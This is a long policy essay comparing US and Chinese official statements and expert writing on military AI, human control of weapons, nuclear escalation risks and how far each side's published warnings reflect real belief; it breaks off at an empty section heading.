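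The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, is mostly about civilian technology. It asks countries to be prudent and responsible with military AI. Xi Jinping used similar language at the World AI Conference in July 2026, when he called for AI to remain "always under human control". He was speaking about AI in general, and a Xinhua commentary on the speech illustrates his call with Chinese rules on cybersecurity and generative AI.

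The subject of strategic stability came up again in November 2025, when China's State Council Information Office (2025) published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The white paper groups AI with missile defence, space and cyberspace as fields that are "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". Chen and Zhu made this argument in more detail in 2018. The white paper blames much of the wider deterioration on "a certain country", plainly the United States.

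The white paper reveals less about China's own forces. Its nuclear section lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving, but does not mention AI, which could affect all three. The office stresses that command of the nuclear forces is highly centralised and that units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission. It also denies that China is in an AI arms race, and adds that China "advances its military intelligence" in line with global trends, where "intelligence" evidently means intelligentisation, not spying.

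Chinese diplomats have barely changed their vocabulary since 2021. In his *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, given at the United Nations in October 2025, China's ambassador for disarmament said the benefits of regulating military AI included more trust between countries, strategic stability and avoiding an arms race (Shen, 2025). All three were also in the 2021 position paper. Chinese scholars became much more specific over the same period.

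Shen spoke again in Geneva on 15 June 2026, at a meeting that *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices. He called military AI an irreversible trend and said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". The summary of his speech reproduced in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) does not mention escalation or nuclear weapons, though the full speech may have mentioned them.

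The Defence Ministry was blunter. On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about AI's part in American operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to the ministry's bilingual text, Jiang replied that letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of control. He said the machines' war on humanity in the American film *The Terminator* might then come true. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow its Claude model to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare.

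The film is a poor guide to the dangers that worry most analysts, since a crisis between two governments can escalate without any machine rebelling. Jiang's complaint about war decisions is closer to their concerns about decision-support systems. He directed it only at the United States, although the PLA is also interested in such systems.

The two versions of Jiang's answer also differ. In Chinese, he said that people should lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. The English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", and Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) includes this in its opening sentence. Foreign readers therefore got a commitment about weapons that the Chinese text did not contain, though a translator may just have added a familiar phrase.

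Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI in a September 2026 article written mainly for Chinese officials. It appeared in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and began with threats to the Communist Party's political security. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

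Chen's sixth risk was about war. In the Chinese text of the article, he wrote that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely can seize the initiative on the battlefield, and that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives a milder English paraphrase, in which algorithms increasingly help to determine how accurate and effective strikes are. Chen does not discuss escalation in this passage, and the danger he implies is that China could fall behind.

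Two days after Chen's article came out, the *PLA Daily* ran a commentary by Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences. The occasion was the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that brings foreign officers and officials to Beijing. Xie warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgement, and that out-of-control autonomous systems might escalate a conflict. The commentary carried only Xie's name, so it is not a statement of policy, but Xie described the danger more directly than the minister did.

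### Washington's rules

The clearest American commitment is in the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. As Saalman summarises it, the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for every critical step in informing or carrying out a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The review covers escalation and strategic stability in detail because they are central to nuclear policy, but it does not explain how AI might upset them. When Saalman wrote in February 2026, the Trump administration had not published its own nuclear review, which made it harder to tell whether American policy was changing.

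A separate Pentagon directive, 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. On safety, it mainly addresses unintended engagements, in which a weapon hits something its operators did not mean to attack.

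The directive is narrower than the dangers that American analysts now emphasise. It applies to weapons, so it does not cover a program that only recommends targets to the crew of an ordinary bomber. Avoiding unintended engagements also would not prevent inadvertent escalation.

In 2023 the State Department promoted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which set out voluntary principles for other countries to endorse on testing, training, legal reviews and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, from February 2023, also asked states to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The final version that November left this out. The Nuclear Posture Review still bound American forces to maintain that control, but Washington dropped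 the explicit nuclear wording from a major text two years before Beijing's white paper omitted it.

The Trump administration's documents are mainly about competition. Saalman notes that in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration recognises new national security risks, including from radiological and nuclear weapons, but puts competitiveness ahead of regulation. The nuclear risk described in the plan is that AI could help someone build a weapon, which is a different problem from a false warning or a mistaken launch.

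In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to treat slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which does not reliably do what its users intend. He also wanted contracts with AI companies to permit any lawful use. That demand led to the dispute with Anthropic and, indirectly, to Jiang's remarks about *The Terminator*.

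The strategy is harsher than the Chinese position paper, but Hegseth was instructing his own department, while Chinese diplomats were addressing other governments. Chen's article is a fairer comparison with the strategy because it was also written for a domestic audience, and Chen, like Hegseth, treated AI as a contest to win. The position paper is best compared with the Political Declaration. In those documents, China paid more attention to escalation, and the United States gave more practical detail about testing systems and switching them off.

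### Control, judgement and "relevant" weapons

The United States deliberately distinguishes control from judgement. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, American diplomats argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, for example by approving whatever strikes it recommended. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and nothing fires until an officer presses a key. The officer has control, but only a minute to consider each target. Now suppose a commander spends a day deciding where an autonomous weapon can operate, for how long and against what. The commander has less control over each shot but may have exercised more judgement.

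This point is reasonable and fits the evidence on automation bias. The weakness is the word "appropriate", which lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement each weapon needs. The standard can also allow people to make all their judgements in advance. In a crisis that changes by the hour, a decision that was sensible when a drone took off may be dangerous by the time it finds a target.

China's phrase sounds stricter, since it calls for control and for the ability to suspend a weapon at any time. But it applies only to "relevant" weapon systems, and none of the Chinese documents defines which ones those are. In a 2022 working paper for the same UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, need no human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon has to meet all of these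 conditions, very few would qualify, since engineers could exempt almost any system by adding a way to stop it. Saalman reports that China argued in 2024 that deciding which autonomous weapons are acceptable would require a legal instrument. Each government can make that decision for itself until such an instrument exists.

Chinese texts also use "human primacy" in a political sense. The white paper states that people, not weapons, should be the decisive element in a war. Mao Zedong made almost the same point in 1938, when his forces had far worse weapons than Japan's. A Chinese officer could therefore read the phrase as a principle about who wins wars and who bears responsibility, while an American engineer might read it as a technical requirement, such as a button or a radio link.

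The decision to use nuclear weapons is the only one to which both governments have applied the phrase "human control". Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control that decision. Saalman notes that China's white paper a year later returned to "relevant weapons systems" without repeating the nuclear wording, and concludes that China's position is open to ambiguity and change. The change in wording worries her partly because China reveals so little about its nuclear command system.

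The omission may mean less than it appears to. Nuclear missiles could easily count as relevant weapon systems, and the white paper's account of centralised command does not appear to allow a machine to order a launch. China also had no need to repeat every agreement in a general document, just as the final version of the Political Declaration did not cancel the Nuclear Posture Review. But repeating the wording would have been easy and would have helped reassure Washington.

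A bigger difference concerns the work that leads up to the decision. The American review covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, while the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision to use the weapons. Suppose a program sorted all the satellite and radar data and produced a warning that an attack was under way, and no analyst checked it before it reached a leader. If the leader then ordered retaliation, a person would have made the decision, but the American rule would also require a person to be involved before the warning reached the leader. Even that rule doesn't specify whether the person must examine the data or can simply pass on the program's conclusion.

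### The example of one cruise missile

Saalman lists China's CJ-10 cruise missile among weapons with autonomous features and calls it "dual-capable", meaning it can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. It flies below the speed of sound, so it takes roughly an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres. Suppose that, in a war over Taiwan, China fires one at an American air base in Japan, and the missile's software can choose between a fuel depot and a hangar when it arrives.

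If China followed the American rules, the software's freedom would depend on the missile's warhead. With a conventional warhead, a commander could make all the necessary judgements before launch and leave the final choice to the software. With a nuclear warhead, people would have to be involved in every critical step in informing or carrying out the decision. The missile would look the same on American radar in both cases. Officers at the base would know only that if the warhead was nuclear, a person had chosen to use it. Human involvement would give some protection against an accidental launch, but it would not help the officers identify the warhead in time.

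Under the Chinese wording, the type of warhead makes no difference. If the CJ-10 is a relevant weapon system, people have to control it with either warhead and, according to the 2021 position paper, should be able to suspend it at any time. Taken literally, that would require a radio link working throughout the flight, which American forces would try to jam. If the CJ-10 is not a relevant weapon system, the commitment does not cover it even when it carries a nuclear warhead. An American planner could therefore read the Chinese commitment as much stronger than Washington's, or as no commitment.

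A treaty requiring human control over every missile able to carry a nuclear warhead would not easily settle this. China would have to accept limits on missiles that it also plans to use in conventional war. The United States would give up less because it mostly uses different missiles for nuclear and conventional roles, though it is developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines that already carry conventional ones. Washington would find it harder to accept a rule requiring human control over all weapons that choose their own targets, because the judgement standard allows them. Each government's preferred wording protects options that its armed forces value.

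### The summits on responsible military AI

Both governments have had a chance to endorse common language at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. The United States endorsed its "call to action", a short, non-binding text, but accounts conflict on whether China did. Reuters reported at the time that more than 60 countries had signed, including China. Saalman, citing the Dutch government's page for the text, counts 58 signatories and writes that China was not among them. The totals may differ because the list changed or because the two counted differently, but neither explanation settles whether China signed.

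China's position on the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, is not disputed. Saalman counts 63 countries that endorsed the summit's "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. Much like the American nuclear review, the Blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. China rejected that text two months before Xi accepted the narrower sentence with Biden. Beijing may have objected to the reference to informing decisions, or to another part of the Blueprint. It may also have objected to the forum, since it argued in its 2025 white paper that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones and that the UN should play the central role.

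The United States backed the texts from the first two summits but changed course at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the final declaration. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation and presented its idea of "human-centered" military AI. China's refusal fitted its preference for the UN. The US refusal came less than a month after the Pentagon's new strategy made speed the priority.

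## How far do published warnings show what each military believes?

A PLA officer who writes that AI will make crises uncontrollable may be expressing a common view in the PLA, repeating an argument from a Western journal or trying to slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. American warnings need the same scrutiny, because many of the people who write them depend on donors or government contracts, and some hope for government jobs. Neither military publishes its war plans or internal assessments of AI, so outsiders have to consider who approved each publication and who it was written for, then compare it with what the armed forces buy and use.

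### How much authority Chinese sources carry

| Source | Who approves it | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and state documents, such as Xi's congress reports and white papers | The top leadership or the State Council | Priorities that officials have to follow | Vague about operations; white papers also address foreigners |
| Doctrine texts, such as *Science of Military Strategy* | A PLA institute or university | The ideas that officers learn | Textbooks, not orders |
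| *PLA Daily* commentary | Military editors | Themes that the leadership wants troops to absorb | A signed article is one author's view, and editors may cut awkward facts |
| Journal articles by PLA authors | Journal editors | Debates and technical problems | Commanders may never read them |
| University scholars | Their institutions and editors | Detailed arguments about escalation | Furthest from the chain of command |

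The most authoritative documents give the least detail about escalation. In his speeches, Xi commits the PLA to intelligentisation but does not explain when a commander may rely on software. The rules that might specify this, such as the outline for joint operations that the Central Military Commission issued in November 2020, are secret.

*Science of Military Strategy* is the best-known public guide to PLA thinking. The PLA's National Defense University published the 2020 edition, and *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes that edition as a decisive turn towards AI-driven war as the main form of future conflict. The book is good evidence of what the university teaches, but Saalman notes that it gives few concrete details about nuclear command. The 2013 edition came from the Academy of Military Sciences, so differences between the two may reflect different authors as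 well as a change of policy.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 article about AI with broad human-level abilities, appeared on page 7 of the *PLA Daily*, in a column on intelligentised warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. The newspaper is written mainly for serving troops, and the article's translator explains that editors check the newspaper's contents against military and party positions. The leadership probably tolerates a warning that passes this review, but an essay on page 7 does not bind anyone.

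Most Chinese warnings about escalation come from journal articles, and how common they seem depends on which articles a researcher reads. Bresnick found that nearly all the authors who discussed escalation were alarmed about it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025 and found that few addressed escalation at all.

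Both findings can be right. Suppose PLA authors publish 1,000 articles on AI, 40 of them discuss escalation, and 38 of those 40 call it a danger. A researcher who looks only at the 40 will find 95% agreement, while one who samples all 1,000 will find the warning in fewer than 4%.

RAND's sample also leaned towards engineering. Its 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and similar American journals would probably contain little about crisis stability either. Wang and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the silence: PLA researchers may not appreciate the danger or be interested in it, they may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or they may leave it to civilians.

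Fear is another possible reason. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power describes widespread removals of generals and admirals, according to Andrew Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). Officers who have seen their superiors removed may prefer not to question doctrine in print.

### War control

Under the doctrine of war control, the PLA aims to keep a crisis from becoming a war or, if war comes, to limit its scale and end it on favourable terms. CNAS's *War Control* (2017), by Burgess Laird, recounts how Americans came to study the doctrine. In 2006 Lonnie Henley, the Defense Intelligence Agency's officer for East Asia, judged that Chinese military writers were still at an early stage in thinking about unwanted escalation. RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2008, using Chinese texts published up to 2005.

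The PLA then wrote much more about crisis control. CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US Navy, reviewed more than two dozen PLA writings, most issued since 2008. It found that controlling crises and conflicts had become an essential mission for the PLA, assigned by higher authorities.

Bresnick notes that the doctrine also treats a crisis as an opportunity. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* quotes the Chinese author Chen Xiancai, who wrote in 2018: "Crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict." The purpose is to advance China's interests without starting a war. Flying bombers closer to Taiwan could count as control if it persuaded the other side to back down. American strategists, including Schelling, have also treated the risk of war as a bargaining tool.

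Chinese confidence in war control depends on quantitative forecasting. Kaufman finds in *Planning for Escalation* that for two decades Chinese authors have believed that planners can forecast a crisis by evaluating every possible course of action with quantitative methods and removing human error. She describes PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk. They seldom acknowledge that an opponent might misread a step they consider calming, and it is unclear how they would handle a situation they had not analysed in advance.

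Most of the writers Bresnick reviewed expect AI to make crises less predictable, which would undermine the doctrine of war control, even though AI also promises such planners more information and faster calculation. Suppose a plan to put pressure on Taiwan has five steps, each with a 95% chance of going as intended. The whole plan then has a 77% chance of staying under control. If better intelligence raised the figure for each step to 99%, as a believer in war control would hope, the overall chance would rise to 95%. If faster weapons and unpredictable software lowered the figure for each step to 85%, the overall chance would fall to 44%, and the writers fear something like this.

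In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel explain that Chinese experts doubt a nuclear war could stay limited, but are confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. American experts worry more about stumbling into nuclear war but are more confident of limiting it. This combination is dangerous because Beijing might miss signs that nuclear use was close, and Washington might use a few nuclear weapons believing it could keep the war limited.

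Chinese planning also treats nuclear weapons separately from conventional ones. Saalman cites a study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute that concluded nuclear launch orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign command. But this caution may not last. Kaufman expects China's confidence in controlling escalation to grow with its capabilities, and thinks Beijing may reconsider whether nuclear weapons are controllable too.

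In September 2024 Bresnick saw no sign that official guidance on crises would soon change, and there has been little sign of change since. NSI's *China's Views on Escalation and Crisis Management* (2025) summarises a March 2025 talk in which Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute still presented "effective control" as China's strategy. Xie Siqiang's September 2026 commentary in the *PLA Daily* was not official guidance. The PLA could have revised its secret regulations without outsiders knowing.

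### Worry, borrowing or messaging

Chinese warnings could reflect sincere worry, arguments borrowed from Western writers, or messages meant to slow American programmes. These explanations can overlap. For example, an officer might find a Western argument convincing, and an official might then use it against Washington.

If the worry is sincere, PLA authors should be criticising China's own systems in articles for Chinese readers, and many do. Wang and colleagues found articles about scarce training data, backdoors, false output from AI models and "information cocoons", in which an officer overlooks anything the software has not selected. Two authors wrote that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. PLA researchers are also looking for ways to reduce such errors. Most of this work concerns losing battles rather than starting wars, but false signals that mislead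 a commander in battle could also mislead one in a crisis.

There is also good evidence of borrowing. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". Ninety mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Chinese interest grew rapidly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a top player at the board game Go in 2016.

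At first, though, American influence spread more enthusiasm than fear. The most cited of the 140 articles explained how AlphaGo worked and what it might do for the military. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote elsewhere that if China fell behind in intelligentisation, it might never catch up. Only a few authors urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI out of vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

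American and Chinese scholars have also exchanged ideas about crises. Laird reports a finding by Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard that a 2006 book of case studies by scholars from both countries had an important influence on Chinese research into crisis management.

Chinese opinion is harder to survey when accounts of it borrow from American work. In his account of Chinese perspectives, Yuan judges the danger of nuclear AI by the same three criteria that CNAS used in *Averting AI Armageddon*, which he cites beside the 2021 *PLA Daily* article. Treating his list as independent Chinese support for CNAS would count the same argument twice. His footnote for the claim that American military AI would undermine crisis stability reads only "Chinese sources here", apparently a leftover placeholder.

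The messaging explanation fits official media better than academic journals. In 2025 a PLA social media account, Junzhengping Studio, attacked Google for loosening its limits on military uses of AI, and the PLA warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". About six weeks after the Defence Ministry's March 2026 remarks about *The Terminator*, Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the *PLA Daily* was urging Chinese forces to integrate AI faster because AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point".

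A government might tell the Americans to hold back while telling its own troops to speed up because it wanted to slow its rival, or because it sincerely feared an arms race and thought it was losing. Specialist journals in Chinese are also a poor way to influence Washington, since few American officials read them.

The worry about unreliable software is probably sincere, because PLA engineers are spending time on the problem. Much of the language about nuclear escalation seems to come from Western writing, but Chinese authors may still believe what they write. Messaging probably plays a larger part in official Chinese criticism of American companies and the Pentagon.

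Actions that require the PLA to give something up would be better evidence. If it required its suppliers to include human approval steps, reliable ways to stop a system or tests with false data, that would make it more likely that its worry is sincere. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024 to learn about its priorities. Researchers could search the same records for safeguards.

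Chinese warnings borrowed from similar Western ones should appear after them, cite them in footnotes, repeat their examples and rarely mention dangers peculiar to Chinese forces. Warnings meant to influence foreign audiences should be most common in English-language statements and when Washington is debating a new programme, and rare in internal PLA journals.

Those internal journals would be the best test, but outsiders seldom see them. Crisis simulations are a partial substitute. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* draws on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. Simulations may reveal assumptions that people leave out of articles, although the Chinese participants know that Americans are watching.

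### What American analysts gain from warning

American analysts can disagree with their government more freely, but a warning can also bring their think tank press coverage, grants and invitations to advise Congress. Stokes, for example, adapted part of his 2024 testimony from the CNAS report he had co-written the year before. An analyst who concluded that military AI posed little danger might have found it harder to get attention, though that doesn't make the warnings insincere.

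Funding can affect which questions researchers ask. RAND initiated its study of PLA views and paid for it from operating income and gifts. The donors included Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving, which also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. It describes the PLA's silence on escalation and uncontrolled AI as a possible blind spot and suggests that the two countries discuss these subjects, which fits the donors' interests. Its main finding is that the PLA authors it reviewed wrote mostly about improving weapons, which is less welcome to anyone hoping for cooperation.

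A RAND project for US Army Pacific used six historical cases and other evidence to identify what makes American policy options more or less likely to cause escalation. An army command that pays for such research probably takes the danger of escalation seriously, whatever its other aims.

Analysts also move in and out of government. Laird spent more than six years in the Pentagon's policy office and also worked at RAND and the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Before joining CNAS, Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that oversaw the directive's 2023 revision. Their writing may therefore be closer to official thinking than a typical Chinese professor's. But analysts who hope to return to government have reason to recommend measures officials might accept. This may partly explain why so many American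 studies call for both faster adoption and more caution.

American warnings are not independent of one another either, because their authors are a small group who attend the same workshops, cite one another and sometimes write together. Some also advise the armed forces on using AI. Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 report on AI and nuclear war, also co-wrote *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026). That report advises the American military to use AI to support larger numbers of weapons, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which gives junior commanders more freedom to act.

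Geist's two reports are consistent with each other, since someone can fear AI in nuclear warning and favour it for deception. Zhu Qichao's warnings are likewise consistent with his calls for speed. Enthusiasm for some uses of AI is therefore weak evidence that an American or Chinese author's warnings are insincere.

### What each military is fielding

Both militaries seem more willing to act on a warning when doing so would also help them fight better. Hacked or unreliable software could lose them a battle, so each has its own reasons to fix it. Acting on warnings about using AI to track nuclear forces or speed up attacks would mean giving up an advantage, and there is less sign of either military doing that.

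The Pentagon's latest report on Chinese military power describes rapid progress and finds that China has been catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that export restrictions have held back China's AI industry, but that smugglers have probably supplied American chips to companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek for projects that could have military uses. These findings describe China's capabilities and don't show what its commanders believe about escalation. The Pentagon also has an interest in stressing Chinese progress, because the report goes to Congress, which decides the Pentagon's budget.

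Wang and colleagues found Chinese news reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, education and simulated training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of autonomous vehicles. The PLA displayed "unmanned intelligent" forces at its September 2025 parade, but a parade does not show how well such systems would work in a war. The lack of evidence of AI in combat roles does not prove restraint either, because software is easy to hide.

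Chinese warnings and Chinese practice conflict most clearly over submarines. Chinese analysts have long feared that AI would help the United States find China's nuclear forces. Yet Yuan cites a study that found China has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual goal of tracking American submarines worldwide. Beijing seems to object more to being tracked than to the technology. The United States is no more consistent, because it looks for Chinese missiles and submarines while American analysts warn that finding them could destabilise a crisis.

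Both militaries also appear to be using AI in equipment connected with nuclear weapons. Saalman lists Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and the guidance of the DF-26 missile, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Her American examples include diagnostics for the nuclear command system, maintenance and planning for the B-52H bomber, and tests of AI-piloted aircraft that could support nuclear platforms. She relies partly on media and industry reports, so some of these uses are less certain than others. None of them lets a machine decide to launch, but AI in Chinese early warning could still produce the kind of misjudgement Chinese analysts fear.

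The Pentagon has been readier to follow its analysts' advice to adopt AI than their advice to be careful. In its January 2026 strategy it put speed first, and it is now giving its entire workforce of about three million access to GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform. On 7 May 2026 the Marine Corps ordered every Marine to complete a basic 45-minute online AI course by the end of the year. The course is only the first step in a five-year plan. It is unlikely to do much about automation bias, which training did not prevent in Skitka's experiments.

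PLA authors have noticed the same weakness in their own forces. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that because an AI model cannot take responsibility for its actions, its users have to ask appropriate questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable. Other PLA authors propose standard courses, a library of case studies and temporary postings to civilian AI projects. The PLA already worries that some of its officers struggle to assess a situation or make decisions on their own, and such officers could find it especially hard to overrule a machine in a crisis.

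## Where do the two communities agree, and where do they part?

American and Chinese analysts describe much the same dangers, but they disagree about who creates them and which steps to reduce them should come first. The table compares how much attention each literature gives to the main mechanisms. "Central" means that major works build their arguments on a mechanism, "present" that several discuss it, and "rare" that hardly any do. The ratings are rough judgements based on the works described so far, not counts of articles.

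| Mechanism | American literature | Chinese literature | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missiles and submarines | Central | Central | Chinese authors fear for their own forces; Americans worry more about how a rival would react |
| Less time to decide | Central | Central | Little difference |
| False alarms and automation bias | Central | Central | Chinese authors took up automation bias later |
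| Autonomous systems meeting | Central | Present | Americans have proposed more detailed rules for drones |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | Present | Central | Chinese authors often point to American cyber operations |
| Cheaper probing and unclear signals | Present | Rare | Chinese authors raise it mainly for satellites |
| Fielding systems too early | Present | Present | Each tends to blame the other for the race |
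| Entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces | Central | Present | Chinese authors discuss it more broadly, with fewer specifics about AI |
| A shift in the conventional balance | Central | Present | Each fears that the other will gain an edge |

Some of the overlap between the two communities comes from reading the same work, but they also agree on some remedies. An essay from CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that both governments consider the possible benefits. Most American analysts would agree. In the Brookings essay, Li Bin sees no major obstacle to a consensus that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons.

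### American superiority or unreliable software

Many Chinese authors think military AI is dangerous mainly because it could extend American superiority. Jiang Tianjiao writes that Beijing blames worsening security threats on the unilateralism of "specific countries" rather than on the technology itself. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. He writes that SpaceX plans to launch 40,000 Starlink satellites, while China has fewer than 1,000 satellites in orbit.

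Jiang fears that Starlink could quickly take on military work in a crisis. Its satellites might also carry interceptors or jammers for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence programme. Jamming is reversible and hard to trace, so a government might use it to test a rival's reactions, and the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. Better-tested software would not remove this danger, which comes from what the satellites can do and who controls them.

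American analysts focus more on what they don't know about China's forces and on how the PLA might behave. They worry about its secrecy, its confidence that it can control how a war unfolds, and the chance that it will field unreliable systems. In 2023, CNAS recommended that Washington prioritise gathering intelligence on China's military AI.

Chinese authors can support their view with official American statements. Li cites the Chinese arms-control scholar Guo Xiaobing, who noted that Golden Dome was the first strategic missile defence that Washington had publicly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Earlier administrations had told Beijing that their homeland defences were not directed at China. Li says that, from a Chinese perspective, Washington has publicly abandoned strategic stability.

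Americans can reply that the danger would remain if the United States lost its lead, because two equally strong countries with bad warning software could still go to war over a false alarm. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, the Chinese scholar Qi (2026) writes that China and the United States both hope to use AI to change the balance in their favour, not merely to preserve the status quo. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

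Each community also accuses the other's government of secrecy. Ding and Jiang list American secrecy among the causes of an AI arms race. They argue that governments arm against the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one, so anything that hides a rival's capabilities or intentions makes an arms race more likely. American complaints about Chinese secrecy follow the same logic, and are somewhat stronger because Beijing publishes much less about its arsenal and military programmes.

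The two explanations fit different mechanisms. American superiority matters most for tracking and missile defence, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and unreliable software for false alarms and automation bias, which could mislead either government regardless of its strength.

### Why the smaller arsenal's owner worries more

SIPRI estimated in 2026 that China had about 620 nuclear warheads. The American military stockpile is roughly six times as large. This gap explains much of the difference in what the two communities fear.

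AI-aided tracking could take away a smaller country's ability to retaliate while only weakening a larger force. If it let an attacker destroy 95% of a rival's missiles, and the attacker's defences could stop another 20, a country with 1,200 missiles would have 60 left, and 40 would get through. A country with 200 would have 10 left, and the defences could stop them all.

Chinese authors notice American research that might seem minor in Washington, because a country with few missiles has less room for error. Ding and Jiang mention a University of Missouri team that trained software to find suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images. They also describe American stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, whose data can help map the bases and patrol patterns of mobile missiles. Neither example shows that the United States could follow most of China's launchers in a war.

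China's expansion of its arsenal weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. If the country with 200 missiles built 400 more, 30 would survive the attack and 10 would get through the attacker's defences. The country would regain some ability to retaliate, which supports Li's claim that China's growth is mostly stabilising. But if better software improved the attacker's tracking so that it destroyed 98% of the missiles, only 12 would survive, and its defences could again stop them all.

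The figure of 620 also overstates how many warheads could reach the United States, since some are for shorter-range missiles. Many of China's new long-range missiles are in silos, which satellites can find without AI. Silos increase the number of warheads a first strike needs. Destroying 300 of them with two warheads each would take 600, about a third of those the United States keeps deployed. But vulnerable silos also push China towards launching on warning. As China relies more on silos, it has less to fear from tracking and more from false alarms, a risk American analysts also stress.

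Americans have good reason to be less sympathetic to Chinese fears than they were a decade ago. China has since more than doubled its arsenal and has not said how large it plans to make it. Ding and Jiang argue that better Chinese warning systems would calm a crisis, while American ones make it more dangerous. Their claim becomes less convincing as the two forces grow more alike. Chinese authors answer that China is still far behind. Yuan describes its arsenal as "small albeit expanding", and a larger American missile defence would raise the number of missiles that China needs.

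Americans also disagree among themselves. According to Li, one school regards China's ability to retaliate as "a fact of life", while another refuses to accept that the United States is vulnerable to it. The second school worries about the "stability-instability paradox": if Beijing felt sure that Washington would not risk nuclear war, it might be more willing to use conventional force, for example against Taiwan.

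Americans who accept vulnerability to Chinese nuclear retaliation see software that finds Chinese missile launchers mainly as a source of danger, while those who do not accept it think the software may help to deter an invasion. Li suggests that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often hold the first view but cannot stop decision-makers from acting on the second. Chinese planners therefore have little reason to rely on reassurance from the experts they meet.

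### AI as a threat to party rule

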